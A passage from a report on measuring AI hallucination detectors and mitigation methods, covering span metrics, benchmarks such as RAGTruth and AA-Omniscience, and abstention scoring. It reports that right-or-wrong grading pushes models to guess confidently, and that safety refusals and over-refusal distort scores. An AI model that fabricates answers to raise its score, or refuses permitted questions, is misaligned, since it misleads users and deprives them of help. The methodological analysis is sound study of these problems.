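Strictly, the formula applies to metrics that average over items, such as accuracy. F1 for a whole test set has to be computed from all the items together, but it depends on the same choices.

The conversion *Π* is easy to overlook, but it can affect a detector's score. If a detector marks doubtful words and the benchmark labels whole answers, the tester has to decide when an answer counts as flagged. One tester might flag an answer with any marked word and another might require several, so they could publish different scores for the same detector on the same benchmark. Conversion usually works only from small units to large ones, because a verdict on a whole answer does not show where the error is.

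### One wrong date in three units

Suppose a model writes, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, is made of iron and opened in 1899." The tower opened in 1889, and the rest is correct.

A response-level benchmark labels a whole answer as hallucinated when it contains a false claim. A detector that flags the answer is scored as correct, even if it did so because of a true claim and missed the false one.

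A claim-level benchmark splits the answer into three claims, about the city, the material and the date. Two are correct, so the answer scores 67%. The detector that flagged the iron is now right about only one claim in three. The split also affects the result. If the annotators listed "the tower has opened" as a separate claim, the answer would score 75%.

The choice of unit changes published hallucination rates too. *HalluLens* (2025) describes two rates used in the benchmark HaluEval 2.0: the share of statements in a response that are hallucinated, and the share of responses with at least one such statement. For the Eiffel Tower answer, these are 33% and 100%. The second rate rises with response length. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 14% of three-claim answers contain an error, compared with 83% of 35-claim answers.

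A span-level benchmark tests whether a detector can locate an error, so it needs a rule for comparing the text marked by the detector with the text marked by the annotator. Exact match gives credit only when the boundaries are identical. Character F1 combines the share of the detector's marked characters that the annotator also marked with the share of the annotator's marked characters that the detector found. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of characters that both marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked.

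Belikova and Rykov propose a containment measure called Span Coverage F1. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the detector's spans that lie entirely inside an annotated span and the share of annotated spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans.

| Annotator's span | Detector's span | Exact match | Character F1 | IoU | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened in 1899 | opened in 1899 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
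| opened in 1899 | 1899 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| opened in 1899 | iron and opened in 1899 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1899 | opened in 1899 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0 |

The second and third rows show that the ranking of the detectors can depend on the metric. The detector that marked too much scores higher on Character F1, while the one that marked only the year scores higher on Span Coverage F1.

### People who mark different words

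Annotators also disagree about where a hallucination starts and ends. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, asked entrants to find hallucinated spans in 14 languages and kept each annotator's marks separate. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025), an entry in the competition, notes that exact boundaries are hard to find because hallucinations are often subtle and depend on context.

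Belikova and Rykov used 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, each marked by about 11 annotators. They treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and scored them against two references built from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union reference contains every character that at least one marked. They also ran a stress test in which a simulated detector marked a single character inside each reference span.

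| Metric | Held-out annotator against the majority | Held-out annotator against the union | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Even a careful human annotator gets an exact span F1 of only 0.288 against the majority annotation. Exact span F1 falls to 0.071 against the union of the annotators' marks, because the union is broader and rarely has the same boundaries as any one annotator's marks. Span Coverage F1 rises from 0.410 to 0.750 because more of the annotator's marks fit inside the broader reference.

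In the stress test, marking one character per span covers 3.1% of the reference text but earns a perfect score on the new metric, Span Coverage F1. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting it with an overlap measure such as IoU.

The human scores also help in judging detectors. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports an average IoU of 0.53 across languages for its Mu-SHROOM system, out of a maximum of 1. An English-speaking annotator reaches only 0.56 against the majority of the other annotators. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but it suggests that 1 is not a realistic target.

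### Faithful to the source or true of the world

A statement is faithful if it agrees with the source supplied to the model, and factual if it is true. Suppose the prompt contains a guidebook page that misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening year, 1889, as 1899. A detector that compares answers with the source should pass 1899, which is faithful but wrong, and flag 1889, which is factual but unfaithful.

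A more common conflict arises when the source doesn't address a claim. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) label a statement as hallucinated if the retrieved documents do not support it, even if it may be true. One example is a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the source doesn't mention payment. They argue that models often get such details wrong and that companies usually tell models to stick to the documents. They tag these spans separately, so a tester who cares only about factual errors can treat them differently.

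Researchers use the standard terms for hallucinations in different ways. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data or reality. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for anything that the supplied context cannot verify. A true statement about credit cards that the context cannot verify would be an extrinsic hallucination under the second definition but not the first.

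### What HaluEval, RAGTruth and FActScore label

Three older benchmarks still in use test for different things. *HaluEval* (2023) contains hallucinations that ChatGPT was instructed to produce and a filter then selected. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) reports that HaluEval has 30,000 generated examples and 5,000 real ChatGPT responses with human labels. RAGTruth contains ordinary answers from six models that were given documents to work from. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for short biographies and checked every claim against Wikipedia.

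| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Mostly synthetic | Natural | Natural |
| Evidence | Depends on the task | Documents in the prompt | English Wikipedia |
| Unit | Response | Span | Claim |
| Labels | Hallucinated or not | Evident or subtle; conflict or baseless information | Supported, not supported or irrelevant |

#### RAGTruth's evident and subtle errors

RAGTruth has four labels for hallucinations. An evident conflict plainly contradicts the source, for example by giving a wrong number. A subtle conflict changes the source's meaning, for example by using a term with a different severity. Evident baseless information is an invented detail, and subtle baseless information is an inference or sentiment that goes beyond the source.

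Evident and subtle conflicts can be hard to tell apart. In one of the paper's examples, the source says that 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and give the best pictures between 24 and 30. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". This is labelled an evident conflict, though many readers would miss it.

Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on the spans. Span-level scores therefore rest on less certain labels than response-level scores. Researchers don't always use the spans. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, computes all its metrics at the answer level.

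RAGTruth scores also depend on which tasks the tester includes. Hallucinations appear in 29.1% of the question-answering responses but in 68.6% of the responses that turn business data into prose. A detector that flagged every response would get an F1 of 0.45 on the first group and 0.81 on the second. Some of the second group's errors are hallucinations under RAGTruth's labelling convention because the data leave a field such as outdoor seating blank and the model writes that there is none.

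#### FActScore's percentage

FActScore differs from the other two because its main score measures the model that wrote the text, not a detector. The score is the share of claims in each response that Wikipedia supports, averaged over responses. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023, and the search-based service PerplexityAI scored 71.5%.

Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker, a detector whose estimate of a model's FActScore was within 2% of the human figure. This does not show that it judges individual claims correctly, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average. Like the original, *OpenFActScore* (2025) splits a text into claims and then checks each one. It also assumes that all claims are equally important, so a wrong birthplace counts no more than a wrong minor film credit.

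FActScore is a measure of factual precision that in practice tests agreement with Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Of these, 43% contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another 23% failed because a page did not mention something it presumably would have if it were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Annotation errors accounted for 10%.

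The score excludes responses in which the model declines to answer, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time. It also has no penalty for omitting facts, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

### Errors written to order

Synthetic errors are cheap and come with labels, but they may look different from real ones. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, studied this in a paper for the 2026 ACL conference. They list seven properties that a good benchmark should have:

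- errors that arose naturally
- test labels that people have verified
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes in them
- both contradictions and unverifiable statements
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they examined meets all seven criteria on their list. Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, does, because they built it to meet them.

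TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers from three models, with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. People labelled each sentence, and an answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence is contradicted or unsupported. Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels per sentence. To find more hallucinations, they kept only questions on which their largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This selection arguably makes the benchmark semi-natural by Belikova and Rykov's definitions.

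The researchers ran the same detectors on several benchmarks. One was a small model, Mistral 7B, that they fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training data. Another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge. The third, SelfCheckGPT, samples several answers to the same question and flags an answer that is inconsistent with the others. The last two columns below show what F1 would be if half the answers were hallucinated, as in HaluEval. They are calculated here from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

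| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth (questions) | TRIVIA+ | RAGTruth, half hallucinated | TRIVIA+, half hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.614 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that natural hallucinations are much harder to detect than synthetic ones. This is true for the fine-tuned model, whose score falls from nearly perfect to about 0.78 even after the adjustment. It evidently learned features of ChatGPT's deliberate errors that real errors lack. The judge, however, catches 87% of the hallucinations in HaluEval and 86% in RAGTruth, with a slightly lower false positive rate on RAGTruth. Its lower score on RAGTruth comes entirely from the smaller share of hallucinated answers, about 18% in the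 test data.

Long sources caused a clearer problem. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.71 with sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 with sources over 5,000. The fine-tuned model's F1 dropped from 0.73 to 0.50. RAGTruth's question-answering sources are at most about 2,800 characters long, so tests on them could not have shown this drop.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a language model supplies the test labels. A version of the judge with three added examples scored 0.93 against these labels and 0.69 against human labels. The detector and the labels came from very similar prompts, so they shared many mistakes. Using a model to label the answers saves money, but it can make a similar model look far better than it is.

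Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found a different flaw in HaluEval. In *PARALLAX*, they compared 22 detection methods, most of which use a model's internal activity. They argue that in four of their six datasets, including HaluEval, the test prompt contains the correct answer. A baseline that only compared the wording of the answers reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 on HaluEval, where guessing gives 0.5. A method with a similar score on HaluEval may be relying on the same differences in wording.

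All 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors of this type. The Claude judge's results show that the errors in RAGTruth's answers can be detected from the text, so the detectors' failure probably concerns internal activity. The answers come from six older models, none of which is among the 12 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu studied, so their detectors presumably read one model's activity while it processed another model's answer. Belikova and Rykov warn that this replaces the original signal with a different one, and they say researchers should disclose it.

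### When word overlap decides what is correct

Many studies ask a model questions with known answers and use a formula, rather than human labels, to decide whether each response is correct. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests how this choice affects the scores of hallucination detectors.

In that study, a response counts as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer is "1813". A model answered in a 12-word sentence that Jane Austen wrote the book and published it in 1813. Only one word matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the score is 0.15, which means the correct answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any response of six or more words fails. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores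 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

The researchers had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from three datasets. They labelled the responses once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. These are the areas under the ROC curve for Mistral's answers to real Google queries (the NQ-Open dataset), without example answers in the prompt:

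| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. eRank, Eigenscore and LogDet use the model's internal activity. Leaving answer length aside, eRank ranks first with ROUGE-L labels. Switching to the judge's labels moves semantic entropy from fourth to first and perplexity from third to fifth.

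When detectors are scored against ROUGE-L labels, word count outperforms every other detector, because those labels largely reflect answer length. ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge. Long answers are also somewhat more likely to be wrong under the judge's labels, so word count still outperforms perplexity there.

The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 45.9%, is the fall in perplexity's score from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as readers would expect, gives a drop of 31%. This is also one of the worst cases. On Llama's answers, perplexity's average score over the three datasets rose slightly, from 0.715 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.725 with the judge's.

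The judge also makes mistakes. Human reviewers checked 200 answers, in a sample chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. The judge's precision was 0.74 and ROUGE-L's was 0.40, with the same recall. The judge also labels refusals to answer as hallucinations. When the prompt included example answers, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions in one dataset, so a detector must flag refusals as well as false answers to score well there. FActScore excludes refusals.

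### HalluScan and the effect of pooling

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) ran six detectors under the same conditions to avoid differences between studies. Four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, giving 600 responses. The responses were labelled by automatic comparison with the reference answers.

The two best detectors were self-evaluation, which asks the model to rate its confidence in its own claims, and self-consistency, which compares five sampled answers. Which one ranks first depends on how the results are combined. The table gives areas under the ROC curve. Its last row was calculated for this report and shows a hypothetical detector that only recognises which dataset a question came from.

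| Detector | All 600 responses pooled | Average over model and dataset pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 | 0.627 |
| Self-consistency | 0.638 | 0.686 |
| Name of the dataset | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The imaginary detector does so well because the datasets have very different hallucination rates. The models were wrong on 2.5% of the school science questions, 74% of the search queries and 93% of the questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Pooling compares a wrong answer to a TruthfulQA question with a correct answer to a science question, and a detector can rank that pair correctly without judging either answer. This advantage disappears if detectors are scored separately on each combination of model and dataset and the scores are then averaged, so that average is the better basis for choosing a detector. On that measure, the difference between the top two detectors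 is within the margin of error.

The average also lacks scores for 18 of the 72 combinations of detector, model and dataset, because three of the four models made no errors on the science questions. The fourth, SmolLM2, made all five errors. Self-consistency scored 0.932 on the science questions when all four models' answers were pooled, but 0.778 on SmolLM2's answers alone. Part of the higher score may therefore come from telling SmolLM2's answers apart from the other models'.

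Three detectors tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Cherif reversed their scores before reporting results, but a user would need labelled examples to do the same. One of the three, which retrieves documents and checks claims against them, scored 0.454 on the pooled responses after the reversal and would have scored 0.546 without it.

Semantic entropy ranked first in *The Illusion of Progress* on Mistral's answers with the judge's labels, but it scored only 0.527 in HalluScan, even after Cherif reversed its scores. *The Illusion of Progress* sampled ten answers from a larger model, while Cherif sampled five from smaller ones. Using a language model as a judge worked fairly well for Chen and colleagues, who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and supplied a source document, but it hardly worked in HalluScan, where it scored 0.510. Cherif ran every model on a single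 free graphics card, so the judge in HalluScan must have been far smaller.

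## Hallucination mitigation measured before and after

Mitigation methods are harder to compare than hallucination detectors because a method's effect is the difference between the error rates with and without it. The rate without the method, called the baseline, depends on the model, the prompt, the documents supplied and the length of the answers. Two careful studies of the same method can therefore report very different effects.

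### A reduction depends on its baseline

A "50% reduction in hallucinations" can mean a fall from 40% of answers to 20%, or from 2% to 1%. Over 1,000 answers, the first prevents 200 errors and the second prevents 10. The second is also harder to establish, because on a test of 500 questions it is a fall from ten errors to five. Even if the method fixed five answers and spoiled none, a useless method that changed five results at random would change them all in the same direction about 6% of the time.

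The measured reduction in errors depends on what a method is compared with. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), describes a technique that splits a question into sub-questions and looks up support for each step. It reduced factual errors by 31% compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and by 38% compared with two widely used models.

Some benchmarks already include a mitigation in the baseline prompt by telling every model to answer only if it is confident. Adding the same advice would probably achieve little on those benchmarks, but could help a lot on one that simply asks the question. The effect of retrieval depends on whether the document collection contains the answer and whether the search finds it. Alansari and Luqman warn that missing or outdated sources can introduce new errors.

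Shorter answers can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a model writes biographies with 20 claims, 15 of them right, and a method shortens them to eight claims, seven of them right. Wrong claims fall by 80%, from five to one, but the reader gets fewer than half as many correct facts.

### One hundred questions and three error rates

Many methods reduce errors partly through abstention, which means declining to answer instead of guessing. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. With a mitigation method, it gets 45 right and 10 wrong and abstains on the other 45. Accuracy falls from 60% to 45%. The fall in errors depends on what the wrong answers are divided by:

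| Wrong answers as a share of | Baseline | With mitigation | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| answers given | 40% | 18% | 55% |
| questions not answered correctly | 100% | 18% | 82% |

The 18% figure appears twice only because there happen to be as many right answers as abstentions. Researchers use more than one of these as "the hallucination rate", so readers need the three counts as well as the percentage.

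If the method withholds answers without changing any, it has withheld 30 wrong ones and 15 right ones. Abstaining on 45 questions at random would leave about 33 right answers and 22 wrong ones. Wrong answers would fall from 40% to 22% of all questions, but the model would still be wrong 40% of the time when it answered. The share of given answers that are wrong therefore shows whether a method abstains on the right questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls this share risk and also reports coverage, the share of questions answered. In the example, coverage falls from 100% to 55% and risk from 40% to 18%.

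To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, a tester has to put a price on a wrong answer. A common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a chosen confidence level. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the confidence above which answering raises the expected score. The baseline scores 60 − 40*t*/(1 − *t*) in total, and the mitigated system scores 45 − 10*t*/(1 − *t*). The mitigated system scores higher when *t*/(1 − *t*) is greater than 0.5, that is, when *t* is greater than one third.

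| *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Baseline | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −45 |

A buyer should therefore prefer the mitigated system if the harm from a wrong answer is more than half the benefit of a right one. In the last row, a system that never answered would score 0, higher than both systems.

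### Does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

Ordinary accuracy corresponds to the first row of the table, where *t* is 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading by accuracy helps explain why hallucinations persist. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their argument starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect the model at this stage to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers choose and tune models by their benchmark scores. If "I don't know" scores zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score, even a random birthday with a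 1 in 365 chance. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding more hallucination benchmarks will not be enough. They want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold *t* and the corresponding penalty for errors in each question's instructions, so that a model can use them to decide whether to guess or abstain.

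The same researchers tested part of the argument in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple mitigation. With the mitigation, each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The method could not increase the number of right answers, because it can withhold the first answer but not improve it. An accuracy leaderboard would therefore rank each model higher without the mitigation, however many errors the method prevented.

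The experiment confirms that accuracy penalises abstention, but it doesn't show that this penalty has made real models hallucinate more. More direct evidence comes from studies of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good outputs and gradually produces more of them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that right-or-wrong rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate and increase its wrong answers in other subject areas. They add a penalty equal to the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model was 90% confident and 0.09 if it was 30% confident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead tests direct rewards for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers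 considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument altogether, on the grounds that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining. On this view, incentives can change the style of the output but not the need to produce it. However, "I don't know" is a series of tokens too, and the training studies show that rewards can make it more likely. The objection is stronger if it is read as doubting whether a model can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

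*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the milder objection that some hallucination would remain under any grading and that incentives only amplify it. It also notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn this preference. New benchmark rules would not change that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of its 2025 paper, maintains that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. A model that never answers would avoid them, but a useful model has to answer some questions it could get wrong.

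Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their three grades (right, wrong and abstained) count a slightly wrong date the same as a dangerous medical error, and they don't fit long answers that are partly right. The stated value of *t* is also somewhat arbitrary, since the harm an error does depends on the product. Stating the penalty may also change the model's behaviour. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this as a mitigation, by stating the payoffs in the prompts of models already in use. A score obtained with a stated penalty may therefore not carry over to a product whose prompt doesn't mention one.

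### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. Models answer from memory, without documents or search, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. With *c* right, *p* partly right, *i* wrong and *a* unanswered questions, the main score is

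100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

This corresponds to *t* = 0.5. The mitigated system in the example would score 35 and its baseline 20. At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest of the 36 models, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have come fourth.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. This rate can make a model look more dependable than its answers are. The last two columns below were calculated for this report from the published figures and leave out partly right answers.

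| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Published hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's published hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's because Haiku abstains much more often. But when either model gave a definite answer, it was right slightly less than half the time.

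Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 57% of those it doesn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led an earlier version of the leaderboard with 44. The difference between 44 and 67 does not measure progress exactly, because the questions changed and most models scored lower on the new set.

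Claude Fable 5.2's entry is also labelled "Default Fallback", which suggests that a second model can take over when the first one refuses. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, scored 93.18% on the science test GPQA Diamond when Claude Opus 4.8 handled the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Those refusals came from safety rules, not uncertainty. A benchmark that scores abstention should count safety refusals separately from abstentions due to uncertainty, and report which model gave each answer.

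A general ranking now also penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the company's Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. The baseline in the example would earn 6.0 of these 15 points and the mitigated system 8.6. A system that never answered would earn 5.0, almost as many as a system that answers everything and gets 60% right.

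The company also runs a legal benchmark that scores a task zero if the work contains any material hallucination. This encourages a model to omit doubtful details from work that would otherwise pass. But it does not discourage invention when a model cannot complete the task without it, because incomplete work also scores zero.

### Two survey tables

Surveys often put mitigation methods side by side, which invites readers to rank them. Alansari and Luqman list 39 methods with their datasets and metrics, and five of the 39 were tested only on private data. A second table gives scores on the most popular datasets. Neither table names the base model, so readers cannot establish from them that any two rows share a model, a dataset and a metric. These are three groups of rows that share a dataset and, at least by the column headings, a metric:

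| Dataset and metric | Methods and scores |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, accuracy | HaluSearch 45.1; uncertainty-aware fusion 48.4; monitoring decoding 50.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries, ROUGE-L | a 2023 summarisation method 26.9; context-aware decoding 27.1; smoothed distillation 27.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | adaptive retrieval 69.0; chain-of-note 76.3; monitoring decoding 80.8 |

In the first group, uncertainty-aware fusion combines the answers of several models, HaluSearch searches through possible reasoning steps, and monitoring decoding replaces risky words as a model writes. A gap of two to five points could easily come from differences between the underlying models. ROUGE-L, the metric in the second group, measures shared wording rather than accuracy. The methods in the third group may not share a metric, since the survey's list of methods gives accuracy rather than exact match for monitoring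 decoding.

None of these scores has a baseline. If monitoring decoding raised one model's score from 78 to 80.8 and chain-of-note raised another's from 60 to 76.3 (the starting figures are invented), chain-of-note would have had a much larger effect despite its lower final score. Alansari and Luqman say that the variety of benchmarks and set-ups complicates direct comparison, and call for standard protocols.

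Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, an August 2026 survey, add costs and limitations to a similar table. But the results they collect are in different units:

| Method | Main result |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 10 points more exact matches on one dataset |
| Model editing, which corrects a fact in the weights | 98.6% of edits succeed |
| Training on another AI's preferences | preferred in 71% of comparisons |
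| Confidence calibration | calibration error falls from 2.54 to 1.14 |
| Self-reflection, in which a model reviews its answer | inconsistency falls from 8.69% to 7.38% |
| Intervention during generation | 32.6 points more on TruthfulQA |

Some of these results don't measure hallucination. Calibration makes a model's confidence more accurate, but it prevents errors only if the product uses that confidence to withhold or check answers. Preference ratings, whether from people or models, may reflect an answer's tone. Self-reflection has a clear before-and-after comparison, but hallucination fell by only 1.3 points, or 15% in relative terms.

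Lamba and colleagues propose five requirements for benchmarks that evaluate mitigation:

- external sources, so that testers can measure the effect of retrieval
- pairs of wrong and corrected outputs, to test whether a model can revise its answers
- reworded prompts, to test whether an improvement survives a change of wording
- feedback data that reward accuracy and punish hallucination
- comparisons of several models in the same set-up

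They rate TruthfulQA as meeting only the third and fifth criteria, although six of the 39 methods in Alansari and Luqman's list were tested on it. They also want benchmarks for monitoring hallucinations in use to cover confidence, error severity, and interventions such as abstaining.

Meeting these five requirements would make a dataset more useful, but its scores could still be impossible to compare. The fifth requires that different models be given the same test. To measure a mitigation method, testers also have to use the same model throughout and change only the method.

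### Switching one method on and off

A fair test runs the same version of a model on the same questions twice, once without the method and once with it. The prompt, documents and settings stay the same except where the method changes them. The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues has this basic form, but they did not equalise costs, and they warn against using it to compare the four models.

If the method checks an answer against documents, the baseline model should have the same documents. Otherwise the measured improvement includes the benefit of the documents as well as that of the check. If the method under test is retrieval, only the second run gets the retrieved documents, and a third run with irrelevant documents of similar length can show whether extra text alone has an effect. To test retrieval and checking together, testers need four runs: with neither, with each alone and with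 both. Suppose the error rate falls from 40% to 20% with retrieval alone, to 25% with checking alone and to 18% with both. Checking then lowers the error rate by 15 percentage points by itself, but by only two when retrieval is already in place.

Results for each question reveal more than totals. Both of these invented methods turn the earlier baseline of 60 right and 40 wrong into 45 right, 10 wrong and 45 abstentions:

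| Without the method → with it | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 45 | 35 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Right → abstains | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong → wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong → abstains | 30 | 25 |

Method A only withholds answers. Method B corrects ten wrong answers but makes five right ones wrong, which would matter in a hospital that already relies on the model. Some answers will change by chance, and running the baseline twice shows how many to expect.

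The baseline should also get a comparable number of model calls. The method that Kalai and colleagues tested makes three model calls per question, two to answer and one to compare. With three calls, the plain model could answer three times and return the most common answer. For methods that abstain, another useful comparison is the plain model with its least confident answers removed until it abstains equally often. If that also leaves 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the new method is no better than filtering by confidence.

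The same grader should mark the runs from before and after mitigation, with the labels hidden. People should also check a sample from each run, because the grader's errors may change when answers become shorter or more hedged.

Finally, testers have to report how the method affects helpfulness. The table by Lamba and colleagues lists a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness for the method with the largest gain on TruthfulQA. A direct measure of lost helpfulness is how often the system abstains on questions the plain model reliably gets right, the equivalent of over-refusal in a safety filter. For long answers, testers can count correct claims as well as wrong ones. They should also record delay and cost, and rerun ordinary tasks such as writing or coding if the method changes the model's weights. If they report the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions from both runs,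 buyers can apply their own value of *t*.

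## Common benchmarks so far and what a standard would have to fix

Guardrail scores would be easier to compare if testers used the same test items, followed the same procedure and reported the same details. Since 2024, researchers, software companies and governments have each standardised part of this. Shared software has made guardrail tests more uniform, but labels still differ between datasets, and most official guidance covers language models rather than guardrails.

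### GuardBench

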